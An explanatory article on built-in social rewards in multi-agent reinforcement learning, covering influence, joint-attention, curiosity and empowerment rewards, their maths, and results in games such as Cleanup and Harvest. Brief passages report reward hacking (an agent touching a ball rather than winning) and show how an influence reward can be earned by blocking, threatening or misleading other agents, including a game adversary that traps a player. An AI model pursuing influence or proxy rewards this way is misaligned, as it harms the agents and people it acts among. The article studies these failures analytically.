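# Built-in rewards for attending to, influencing and copying other agents

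## What is a built-in social reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score usually comes from a task, such as winning a game. A built-in social reward is a score that the designer adds for social behaviour itself, whether or not that behaviour helps with the task. An influence reward raises the agent's score for actions that change what another agent is likely to do, a joint-attention reward for attending to the same places or things as another agent, and an imitation bonus for doing what another agent did.

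Engineers study such rewards because they want groups of agents to coordinate and to learn faster. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the group. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 combinations and six agents have 15,625. *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that can catch a moving stag only by stepping on it at the same moment. Agents exploring at random rarely do this, but they may be more likely to if both are attending to the stag.

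Some AI safety researchers are interested in social rewards for a different reason. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, argues that the reward function is a very small part of an agent's code but largely determines how the agent ends up behaving. For example, a board-game program such as AlphaZero learns to win because it is rewarded for winning, and would become expert at losing if the sign of the reward were flipped. He thinks inborn drives play the same role in the human brain and sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms. Nobody knows what reward code would do this for a powerful artificial agent, so he wants to work out which drives do it in people. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes human social instincts as a suite of innate reactions and drives. He also expects the field to return from language models to agents shaped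 mainly by their reward functions, which he admits is a minority position. The agents that researchers have trained on social rewards are mostly small neural networks in simple game worlds, so any lesson from them about people or powerful AI is tentative.

### An agent in an orchard

In a simple example, agents A and B move around a grid with apples on some of its squares. Agent A can step up, down, left or right, or stand still. It gets one point for each apple it collects.

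A's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in an image of the nearby squares and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. At first the probabilities are nearly equal, so A wanders. When A happens to reach an apple, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the steps that led there more probable.

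The algorithm looks further ahead than the next point. It tries to raise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agent therefore has a reason to take the shorter path. With γ = 0, it would consider only the immediate reward.

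The points for apples are the task reward. An intrinsic reward is one the designer adds for a kind of behaviour, whether or not the task also rewards it. The name comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its own satisfaction rather than for a separate result (Nguyen, 2024, *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*). Other people can be intrinsically motivating too, so "intrinsic" does not have to mean "internal".

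Nearly all social rewards enter the sum in the same way:

total reward = task reward + β × social reward

*Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) gives this form for intrinsic rewards in general. The weight β (beta) sets how much a point of social reward counts relative to a point of task reward. Suppose A earns 0.2 points of social reward for each step it attends to the same tree as B, and fetching the nearest apple takes five steps, during which it earns no social reward. By fetching the apple, A gains 1 point and gives up 5 × 0.2 × β = β points. If we ignore discounting, A does better to fetch the apple when β is below 1 and to leave it when β is above 1.

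Designers find a workable weight by experiment, and they often change it during training. Lee and colleagues start with β at zero because the other agents attend more or less at random early in training, so an agent would learn nothing by matching them. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gradually raise the weight of their influence reward, over periods ranging from 20 million to 350 million steps.

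A badly chosen bonus can lead an agent to pursue the bonus instead of the task. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A known way to avoid this is to give the bonus the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for situations, s is the situation before the step and s′ is the one after it. The agent then loses on leaving a good situation whatever it gained by entering it, so the bonuses cancel out over time and the best policy stays the same. A bonus given at every step for attending to a neighbour, or for affecting it, does not in general have that form, so the best policy under a social reward is not guaranteed to be the best policy for collecting apples.

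### Four places to build in a social bias

A designer who wants A to attend to B can change the reward. The designer can also keep the reward the same and change how the network learns, what input it receives and how its parts connect, or the environment it trains in.

A designer can change how the network learns by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra error score that training reduces by adjusting the network's connections. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) put novices in a world with experts, agents that already knew the task, and trained each novice's network to predict the next image from the current image and the novice's own action. They consider a novice that sees an expert open a door but finishes the episode without any reward. The standard method multiplies each adjustment to the policy by the return that followed,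 so a return of zero produces no update, and the novice learns nothing from the demonstration. The prediction loss is not zero, because the network did not predict the open door. To reduce that loss, the network has to get better at predicting how doors behave and, indirectly, what experts do.

None of this rewards the novice for copying. Ndousse and colleagues note that a novice that gets a low reward from following another agent can learn to avoid following it. Such losses also don't always help. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents with a loss for predicting other players learned no better than agents without one, and in almost all cases did worse.

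Another route is through the network's inputs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a map of where its partner was attending one step earlier, and adds a loss that trains the agent's own attention towards the objects its partner will attend to next. No agent receives a reward for sharing attention. In the simplest test, two agents that trained separately must pick the same one of five cards without talking. Each sees the cards in a different order and with different colours, so a habit such as "always pick green" is useless, but the agents have seven steps of pointing before they choose. With unfamiliar partners, the method did better than the methods it was compared with in this game and in two harder ones.

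Finally, the designer can build a world in which watching others helps agents score higher. Ndousse and colleagues made one in which agents must visit several identical-looking tiles in the right order and lose points for mistakes. An agent loses fewer points by watching an expert than by finding the order alone, so it has a reason to watch even if it is rewarded only for its own points.

Jaques and colleagues compared several of these options in two apple-collecting games. Agents that could see what the others had just done, even outside their normal field of view, collected more as a group than standard agents. Agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more than either. In a later experiment, each network also had to predict the other agents' next actions. The prediction task alone helped somewhat, and it helped more when the agent also used its predictions to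 calculate an influence reward. The comparison covers only two games, with five random starts per setting, but it separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the extra information.

The distinction matters because only the reward gives the agent something it will give up apples to get. Suppose B wanders off to a corner where nothing grows. If the social reward is large enough, A keeps following B and collects nothing, and further training reinforces the habit. If A's interest in B came from an auxiliary loss, an extra input or a helpful training world, following B no longer earns reward, and further training will tend to weaken the habit. Until then, the two versions of A may behave exactly alike. Someone who only sees A following B cannot tell whether A has a social reward or has learned that B tends to find apples. The same difficulty arises with a child who copies a parent.

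Lee and colleagues relied on this difference when they designed their joint-attention reward. They used a reward, rather than directly training the networks to make their attention match at every step, so that an agent could look away from what the others were attending to when that would earn more points later.

### Putting numbers on influence and attention

To reward social behaviour, a designer has to measure it. The designer might measure how much agent A changed agent B's behaviour, or how closely A's attention matches B's. Both measures compare probability distributions, which are lists of possibilities with a probability for each, adding up to 1. B's policy gives a distribution over its next action. An attention map is a distribution over squares, showing what share of the network's attention falls on each.

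Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P departs from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence of P from Q is the average, using the probabilities in P, of the logarithm of how much more likely each possibility x is under P than under Q. Suppose B is at a fork. Averaged over whatever A might do, B goes left half the time. After A steps left, B goes left with probability 0.9. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If A's step made no difference to B's choice, the divergence would be zero. The influence reward is based on this kind of comparison.

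KL divergence is lopsided. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53, and the result is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 bits when two agents spread their attention identically and 1 bit when they attend to entirely different squares. The joint-attention reward of Lee and colleagues is the negative of this divergence, summed over pairs of agents, so the best possible score is zero. They also tried KL divergence and got similar performance. The reward doesn't depend on what the agents attend to, so two agents looking at the same patch of bare ground score as well as two looking at the same apple.

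A also could not work out this reward for itself, because the training program reads each agent's attention map directly from that agent's network. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses "intrinsic" more strictly, for rewards that depend only on what the agent itself observes, which excludes the joint-attention reward. A human brain has no access to other people's attention maps either, and would have to rely on clues such as where their eyes are pointing.

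Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, −Σ p log p, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If A steps left or right with equal probability and B goes the same way nine times out of ten, an observer who hasn't seen A's move has 1 bit of uncertainty about B's. After the observer sees A's move, 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information is the average of such KL divergences over everything A might do.

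Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call mutual information a general measure of dependence. Dependence does not imply causation. If agents A and B both run towards every apple that ripens, their actions share a lot of information even though neither agent affects the other.

### Curiosity and empowerment

Two older intrinsic rewards use the same mathematics without referring to other agents. A curiosity reward is given for novelty, for prediction error or for improving predictions. The simplest version gives a reward of 1/√N for visiting a situation that the agent has met N times. Another rewards surprise, −log q(s′ | s, a), where q is the probability that the agent's model assigned to what happened next. Rewarding surprise leads to the well-known "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent in front of a screen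 of random static can never learn to predict it and so may never leave. Murphy explains that one remedy is to reward information gain, the KL divergence between the model's predictions after an update and before it. Once the model has learned that static is random, watching it brings no further reward.

The auxiliary loss described earlier used prediction error to train the network on whatever the agent happened to see. Using prediction error as a reward encourages the agent to seek out things to observe.

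Empowerment is how much control an agent's actions give it over its own future states. Formally it is the largest mutual information the agent can achieve between its action A and the next state S′, starting from state s:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Belikov illustrates this with a small grid. In the central square, each of the four moves leads to a different square, so there are four possible outcomes and empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. An agent with this reward tends to stay where it has many options. Jaques and colleagues describe their influence reward as a social form of empowerment because it replaces the agent's own next state with another agent's next action.

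## How does a reward for influencing others work?

Jaques and colleagues designed a reward that agent A earns for changing how agent B acts. It compares B's response to A's actual choice with what B would have done on average had A acted differently in the same situation. The bigger the difference, the more A earns. Neither agent has to benefit from the change.

### Calculating the reward

Suppose A and B come to a fork in the orchard. A steps left or right, and B sees which way A went before choosing. B goes left with probability 0.9 if A stepped left and 0.1 if A stepped right. The training program has access to B's network, so it can compute these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from B's behaviour.

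If A steps left, the program works out A's reward like this:

1. It looks up B's action distribution given what A did, which is 90% left and 10% right.
2. It replaces A's step with the alternative, changes nothing else, and runs B's network again. If A had stepped right, the distribution would have been 10% left and 90% right.
3. It averages these distributions, weighting each by how likely A was to take that action. The result is B's marginal policy, which is the best guess about B for someone who doesn't know what A did. If A steps left half the time, the marginal policy is 50% left and 50% right.
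4. It calculates the KL divergence of B's actual distribution from the marginal policy. These are the same two distributions as in the earlier fork example, so the answer is again 0.53 bits, or about 0.37 nats.
5. It does the same for every other agent that A can influence, and adds up the results.

Nats are the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. As a formula, A's influence reward c is:

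c = Σⱼ D( p(bⱼ | a, zⱼ) ‖ p(bⱼ | zⱼ) )

p(bⱼ | zⱼ) = Σ p(bⱼ | ã, zⱼ) p(ã | zⱼ), summed over every action ã that A might have taken

Here a is the action A took, bⱼ is the action of another agent j, and zⱼ is everything else that j's choice depends on, including what j can see and the memory stored in its network.

Holding z fixed makes this a measure of causal influence. In the earlier case of two agents that both run towards every ripening apple, replacing A's action leaves B's distribution unchanged, so A gets no reward for influence.

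In this basic version, A and B act within the same time step, so A has to choose first and B cannot influence A in return. Jaques and colleagues therefore divided the agents into influencers, which moved first and earned the reward, and agents that could only be influenced.

A test of whether the reward worked as intended used a small world in which one agent sits in a closed box. Another agent can open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. Standard agents learned to ignore the box and opened it in 0% of runs. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward rose sharply when the box opened and the freed agent's behaviour changed.

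### Why rare actions earn more

On average, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. To see this for a single neighbour B, weight the reward for each action a by how often A takes it:

Σₐ p(a | z) D( p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z) )

= Σₐ Σ_b p(a | z) p(b | a, z) log [ p(b | a, z) / p(b | z) ]

= Σₐ Σ_b p(a, b | z) log [ p(a, b | z) / ( p(a | z) p(b | z) ) ]

The second line is the KL divergence written out. To get the third, we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a | z) and use the fact that p(a | z) p(b | a, z) is the probability of both actions happening together. This is the standard definition of the mutual information between the two actions, given the situation z.

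Jaques and colleagues rewarded A with the separate divergence for each action rather than the mutual information itself. They did this so that A could learn which of its actions had an effect, which should make the reward easier to learn from. They also note that A's policy may not end up maximising mutual information, since that depends on how training goes.

The reward for a single action can differ greatly from the average. Suppose B responds to A as before, but A now steps left 90% of the time. B's marginal policy becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% left. When A steps left, B's probability of stepping left rises only from 82% to 90%, but when A steps right, it falls to 10%.

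| How often A steps left | Reward for left (nats) | Reward for right (nats) | Average reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0 | never happens | 0 |

B is equally responsive in every row, and only A's predictability differs. A leader who always went the same way would earn no reward, however faithfully the others followed, because the others' behaviour would never differ from its average. Under this formula, an agent earns little for habitual actions and can earn a lot for rare ones.

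An agent rewarded only for influence would therefore step right more often until the two actions earned the same reward, which in this example happens when it steps right 50% of the time. The reward favours varied behaviour only if others respond to it. If B ignored A, B's distribution would be the same after either step, and both steps would earn zero.

Jaques and colleagues also tried replacing the KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence and with pointwise mutual information, which depends only on the action B took. In the 50% case, if A steps left, pointwise mutual information gives it a reward of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 when B also goes left and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 when B goes right. The average is again 0.37, but single rewards are noisier and can be negative. Jaques and colleagues found the choice of measure made little difference. Their best settings for the basic reward used Jensen–Shannon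 divergence in one game and pointwise mutual information in the other.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The main experiments used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which five agents collect apples on a grid. Both are sequential social dilemmas, games played over many steps in which each agent can gain by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. An agent gets 1 point per apple. It can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits.

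In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing. In the version in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), the growth rate falls linearly as waste increases and reaches zero at a threshold. Agents can clear the waste, but they earn nothing for it and can't pick apples while they do it, so each agent earns more if it picks apples while another cleans.

In Harvest, which has no river, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. They cannot grow back on a square once no apples are left around it (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*). An agent that eats the last apples in a patch gains a few points and destroys the patch for everyone. To do well, agents have to spread out and leave some apples uneaten.

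In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of large language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, versions of both games with hidden rules. In the Harvest version, every team eventually used up the apples.

Jaques and colleagues trained much simpler agents, using a standard learning algorithm called A3C. Each agent had its own small network, which took in an image of the nearby squares and had a memory of 128 units. The researchers measured success by the group's total reward, averaged over the five random starts.

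### Influence through movement

In the first experiment, influencers used the basic reward described above. In Cleanup, the final group score was 190, compared with 89 for standard agents. In Harvest, it was 1,073, compared with 485 for standard agents.

Jaques and colleagues then looked at recordings of high-scoring groups to see what the influencers were doing. In one Cleanup group, only one agent had the influence reward. The other four wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved across the map only to go after an apple.

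The influencing agent's movements came to work as a signal. When it set off, an agent that could not see the apple had reason to think there was one in that direction, and changed its plans. An agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet if the influencing agent did not head for the orchard. Nobody had programmed this signal, and the agents had no other way to send messages.

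This behaviour is consistent with how the reward is calculated. Neighbours have a reason to respond to an agent that moves only for apples, whereas an agent that wanders constantly tells them little by moving and so has little effect on them. The recordings cover only selected groups, so they don't show how often influencers develop such a signal, although Jaques and colleagues report a similar effect in Harvest.

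### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, the agents had a separate channel for messages. At every step, each agent sent one symbol from a small set, and every other agent received it on the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning, and agents were not penalized for sending them. Earlier researchers had found that self-interested agents usually don't learn to use such a channel.

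Each network now had two outputs. One chose movements and learned only from the task reward. The other chose symbols and learned from a weighted sum:

reward for the message = α × task reward + β × influence reward

The program calculated influence as before, but replaced the agent's last symbol instead of its last movement. The comparison agents had the same two outputs but learned what to send from the task reward alone.

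Groups with the influence reward learned faster and scored higher for most of training, finishing at 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the part of the network that chose symbols did best with α set to zero, meaning that it got no reward for apples and learned only from whether its messages changed what others did. In Harvest, the best setting kept the full task reward and added a large influence reward.

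A speaker earns the influence reward only if a listener responds to its message, and listeners learned how to move only from the reward for collecting apples. They had no reason to keep responding to useless messages. Agents that were influenced more also tended to collect more reward, as we would expect if the messages were informative.

Jaques and colleagues used two measures to test whether the symbols meant anything. The first, speaker consistency, is high when an agent always sends the same symbol while doing the same thing, such as cleaning the river. It was higher for agents with the influence reward. The second, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another agent's next action. It was close to zero for the comparison agents.

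For the influence agents, coordination was high only when influence was at or above its average. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10% of steps, so a few strong effects accounted for much of the total. Listeners seem to have ignored most messages and acted on only a few. However, the high coordination at those moments follows partly from the definition of influence, which measures how much a message changes the next action.

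### Influence through a model of other agents

In both of these experiments, the training program had to look inside other agents' networks to calculate the reward. An animal or a robot among strangers could not do that. In the third experiment, each agent instead made its own prediction, without this access.

Each agent got a second set of network layers, called a model of other agents. These layers learned to predict what each of the others would do next, based on the agent's own view and everyone's previous actions. The agent could then calculate its influence internally. It used the model to predict how its neighbours would have responded if it had acted differently, and compared this with the prediction for the action it had actually taken.

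Since the model predicts the next time step, no agent has to move first, and all five can influence one another. Each agent can also train separately, without a central program that reads the others' policies. The agent still needs to know what the others did, and in these experiments it received their latest actions as input.

This version outscored agents that only learned to predict the other agents. Its final score was 392 in Cleanup, the highest of any version, but 588 in Harvest, the lowest of the three influence versions.

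A poor model gives poor estimates of influence. Predictions are especially unreliable for agents that are out of sight, so Jaques and colleagues gave the reward only when the influenced agent was in view. An agent can therefore get more reward by staying near others, whether or not it has anything useful to signal. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it reasonable, because people also seek company. They also mention an earlier design in which video-game characters tried to maximise their control over the player's future situation. Those characters mostly stayed close to the player.

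None of the comparison agents earned a reward simply for being near others, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from influence and how much from keeping the group together. Staying close might also explain the weaker result in Harvest, where agents need to spread out, but the experiment did not test this.

### How strong are the results?

Before this work, the best scores in the two games came from inequity aversion, a method in which agents lose reward when their rewards differ too much from other agents' rewards. The table gives the final group scores.

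| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier best) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through movement | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a model of others | 392 | 588 |

All six scores from agents with the influence reward were higher than those of the standard agents, but only three were higher than those of inequity-averse agents. No version of the influence reward outperformed inequity aversion in both games. The version that needs the least information about other agents did better than inequity aversion in Cleanup but worse in Harvest.

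Jaques and colleagues argue that the comparison still favours influence agents, because inequity-averse agents have to see one another's rewards and influence agents do not. That advantage is smaller now, because Mohamed and colleagues found a way around the requirement. Their agents learn a model of their own reward and use it to estimate other agents' rewards from what happens to those agents. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with these estimates outscored those that saw the true rewards.

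The scores also come from the best settings a random search found for each version and game, and those settings differed a lot. The best number of influencers was one in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best basic version also gave the influenced agents an influence reward. The best weight β ranged from 0.146 for influence through movement in Cleanup to 4.825 for messages in Harvest.

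An agent that earns 0.37 nats at every step, as in the fork example, would receive 0.23 points per step with the best Cleanup weight for the model-based version, 0.62. It would take four or five steps to match the value of an apple. With the best Harvest weight, 2.521, it would receive 0.93 points per step, which is nearly the value of an apple. A designer therefore could not have assumed that the weight that worked in one game would suit the other.

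Jaques and colleagues checked whether the results depended on a single lucky setting. They averaged over the five best settings for each version, with five random starts each, and the influence agents still did better. This makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show how the method performs with typical settings, or in a new game where nobody has searched for good ones.

They also left out every Harvest run in which an agent failed to learn to collect apples, because the other four agents then have less competition and the group score goes up. This is a sensible rule that earlier researchers had also used, but it shows that a group can score highly without cooperating. In a separate test, they trained agents directly on the whole group's rewards, and in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20 points, at least one agent got a reward of zero or less. To account for this, they multiplied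 each group's score by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers have had less success with the influence reward in these games. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, built their own version, which uses a model of other agents, and trained groups of five. In Cleanup, agents with this reward did only slightly better than standard agents and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward that ignores others. Groups whose members could see one another's rewards did better. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well.

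This is weak evidence against the original finding because the training was so much shorter. Xiang and colleagues wanted to test whether agents could learn from limited experience, so they stopped training after at most one million steps. In the original experiments, it could take hundreds of millions of steps just to bring the influence reward up to full strength. Xiang and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, PPO. Their result does suggest that the influence reward doesn't produce cooperation quickly.

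In his master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with empowerment in the same two games. He found no conclusive evidence that the added rewards changed the outcome. He used PPO, which failed in Harvest, and did not tune the settings. Since the original results relied on careful tuning, the thesis mainly shows that such rewards don't work automatically.

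The evidence is better in games where all the agents share a single team reward. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the original influence reward as a baseline for their own method. The influence reward raised the final score from 34.1 to 42.9 in a game where five predators chase prey, and from 15.3 to 26.8 with ten agents. It made almost no difference in a navigation game. Yu and colleagues had no reason to make a competing method look good, so the gains are probably real. But because these agents share a reward, they only have to coordinate and don't face the conflict between personal and group interests that makes Cleanup and Harvest difficult.

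### Later versions of the reward

Several researchers have since changed what counts as influence. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for reaching situations where its actions could affect another agent, instead of for the particular action it takes. In the paper's example, almost anything a robot does will affect a second robot if it is close by and in the second robot's path, but nothing it does will have an effect if it is far away.

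Their reward is the mutual information between A's action and B's next state, given A's current state s:

influence of A on B = I(S′_B ; A | S_A = s)

They calculate it as if A picked its action uniformly at random, whatever A's real habits are. This removes the penalty on predictable behaviour. If we treat B's turn at the fork as the outcome, A would earn 0.37 nats for arriving at the fork, even if A always went left. When Du and colleagues used actions from the agents' past behaviour instead of random ones, performance dropped.

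In games of pursuit, navigation and forming a line with three to five agents, the method did better than the original influence reward throughout, and matched or beat the other methods. The best weight was 0.01, out of those tried from 0 to 0.5. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in their pursuit game, the newer reward was still ahead, but only by 45.4 to 42.9. The newer reward also brings back the need for central training, because calculating it uses information about all the agents.

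Other variants change the target of the influence. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity to help a group explore. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates several agents' efforts on the same key parts of the game. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still compares the action an agent took with those its policy might have chosen, but applies the comparison to the parts of the game state that respond directly to the action. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents go back to maximising control over their own futures and treat the others as interference.

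Yu and colleagues' method deals with two further problems. First, the original reward measures only another agent's immediate response, but some useful actions take longer to have an effect. For example, a predator that moves out of a teammate's way changes little at first, but the teammate may be in a better position a few steps later. Second, an agent can have a large effect that makes things worse, such as by blocking a teammate's route.

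To capture delayed effects, the training program uses a learned model of the game to simulate the three steps following an agent's real action and each of 64 alternatives, with all agents following their own policies after that action. The effect score is the average difference between the teammates' simulated futures with the real action and with the alternatives. The program multiplies this score by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team is doing better than expected at the task, so an action that changes a lot while the team's prospects get worse earns little.

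In the pursuit game, this method scored 57.6. Without the multiplier it scored 47.3, and when it simulated only one step ahead it scored 41.8, slightly less than the original influence reward. But simulating further ahead helps only if the simulation stays accurate. On three maps of a StarCraft combat game, agents won 88.8% of battles when the program simulated three steps and 68.2% when it simulated ten. Agents with no influence reward won 75.6%, so they did better than agents whose influence reward was badly estimated.

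## When does a drive to influence others help them, and when does it harm them?

The influence reward measures how much A changes B's behaviour, not how the change affects B. A can earn it by giving B useful information, but also by blocking B's way or threatening B. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be non-cooperative. Whether their reward leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on its weight β.

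### Obstruction can earn as much as help

Suppose an apple is equally likely to be down the left or the right path at the fork. Only A can see it. A always steps towards the apple, and B follows nine times out of ten. By guessing, B would find the apple 50% of the time, so A's presence raises B's chances to 90%.

Now suppose the apple is always on the left and B can see it. When the path is clear, B goes left nine times out of ten. But on a random half of turns, A stands in the way, and B gets past only one time in ten. B's chance of getting the apple falls from 90% to 50%.

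| | A informs B | A blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of an apple without A | 50% | 90% |
| B's chance of an apple with A | 90% | 50% |
| A's influence reward per turn (nats) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The reward is the same because the probabilities in the formula are the same. In both cases, one of A's actions makes B go left 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and B cannot tell in advance which one A will choose. When A is the blocker, it earns the reward even when it steps aside, because B would have acted differently if A had stayed.

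An agent can also influence others through threats. If the other agents in Cleanup or Harvest learned to avoid A's beam by retreating whenever A turned towards them, A could gain influence just by turning. In the test with the closed box, influence led one agent to free another, but this depended on the second agent starting inside the box, where letting it out was the way to change its behaviour. If it had started outside, shutting it in might have earned a similar reward.

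The task reward doesn't always stop A from harming B. If A needs B to clean the river, harming B may leave A with fewer apples. But if they compete for the same apples, blocking B leaves more for A, and the task reward and the influence reward both favour blocking.

### Can a listener protect itself by ignoring messages?

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids this problem. A can physically block B, but it cannot force B to act on a message. Since B learns only from task reward and can ignore useless messages, A must send useful information to keep its influence.

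Across 100 sampled combinations of settings and random starts, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more task reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Both were statistically significant, though the one in Harvest was fairly weak.

These correlations don't show that the messages caused the higher rewards. Good settings could make an agent both better at collecting apples and more responsive to messages, even if the messages contributed little. A more direct test would scramble the messages that reach a trained listener and measure how many fewer apples it collects. The comparison between groups is better evidence, because groups with the influence reward outscored groups that had the same message channel but no influence reward.

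The argument also assumes that the agents meet repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker who lies will lose influence as the listener learns to ignore it, but a speaker who meets the listener only once has no future influence to lose.

Repeated meetings limit how much A can lie, but they don't stop A from lying altogether. Suppose A points B to the correct path 80% of the time and to the wrong one otherwise. B gets the apple 80% of the time by following A and 50% of the time by guessing, so B does better to keep following A, even though A misleads it one time in five.

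The argument also doesn't rule out threats. Suppose A sends a particular symbol before firing its beam at anyone who stays near the apples. B does better by leaving when it receives the symbol, so the message is useful to B, but B would do better still if A were not there. By learning from task reward, B comes to ignore empty messages but also to give in to credible threats.

### Whose control counts?

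A designer can instead specify whether the other agent should gain or lose. One way is to use empowerment, the measure of an agent's control over its own future. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a video-game companion that maximises a weighted sum of three quantities. These are its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and its control over what the player will perceive next, which they call transfer empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion into an adversary by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The main settings were:

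| Character | Weight on its own empowerment | Weight on the player's empowerment | Weight on control over the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Adversary | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Neither character learned from experience. At each turn, a program simulated what could happen over the next few moves and picked the action with the highest score.

The companion shot an enemy that was about to shoot the player. It followed the player through a narrow corridor and tended to stand diagonally from the player, where it was not in the way. When enemies threatened both of them and the player had only one health point left, it sacrificed itself. At first, however, the companion sometimes avoided the player, because its simulations included the possibility that the player would shoot it. The designers had to make it disregard moves by the player that would probably kill the companion.

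The adversary's behaviour depended on what it could do. On a platform surrounded by lava, it stood in the player's way. When the designers let it push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When they also let it heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player enough to prevent death and not enough to allow an escape. A living player gave the adversary something to control. When the designers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

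The weight on control over the player is positive for both characters. It mainly kept them where they could affect the player. This usually meant staying close, but in a room with remote-controlled turrets, the adversary stayed by the triggers on the other side of a wall. The influence reward is most like this third quantity, which served a friend and an enemy equally well. The important difference between the two characters was whether they gained or lost when the player had more control. These were demonstrations in hand-built scenes, so we can't tell from them how reliably the formula would work in other games.

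In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, an egoistic agent raises its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent raises another agent's. Neither is rewarded for controlling others. The first test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could twist the hinge of its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured its control over that pendulum's angle.

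When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back, even though the stronger agent had no goal of harming the other. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand agent got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not under egoistic control.

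The second test used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and each lost much of its control over its own heading. Egoistic agents kept more control by splitting into two streams that moved in opposite directions.

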